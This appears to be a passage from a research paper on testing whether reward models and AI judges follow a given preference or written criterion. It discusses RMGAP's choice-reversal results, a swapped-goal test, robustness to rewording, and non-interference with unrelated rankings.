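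RMGAP comes close to it by presenting the same answers under opposed preferences. The best model correctly reverses its choice on between 40% and 70% of the pairs. But the preference is part of the request, so the result may not hold for a separate principle or rubric. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's test with swapped goals did use a separate input, but it was a label for the goal rather than a written criterion. Accuracy in that test was not far above guessing.

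A full test of a written criterion would also check that rewording the criterion doesn't change the ranking. The large general models in RMGAP seldom kept the same ranking after rewording when they ranked four answers at once. The test should also check that the criterion doesn't affect the ranking of pairs it doesn't concern. For example, a judge told to prefer brief answers should still rank a correct answer above an equally short wrong one.
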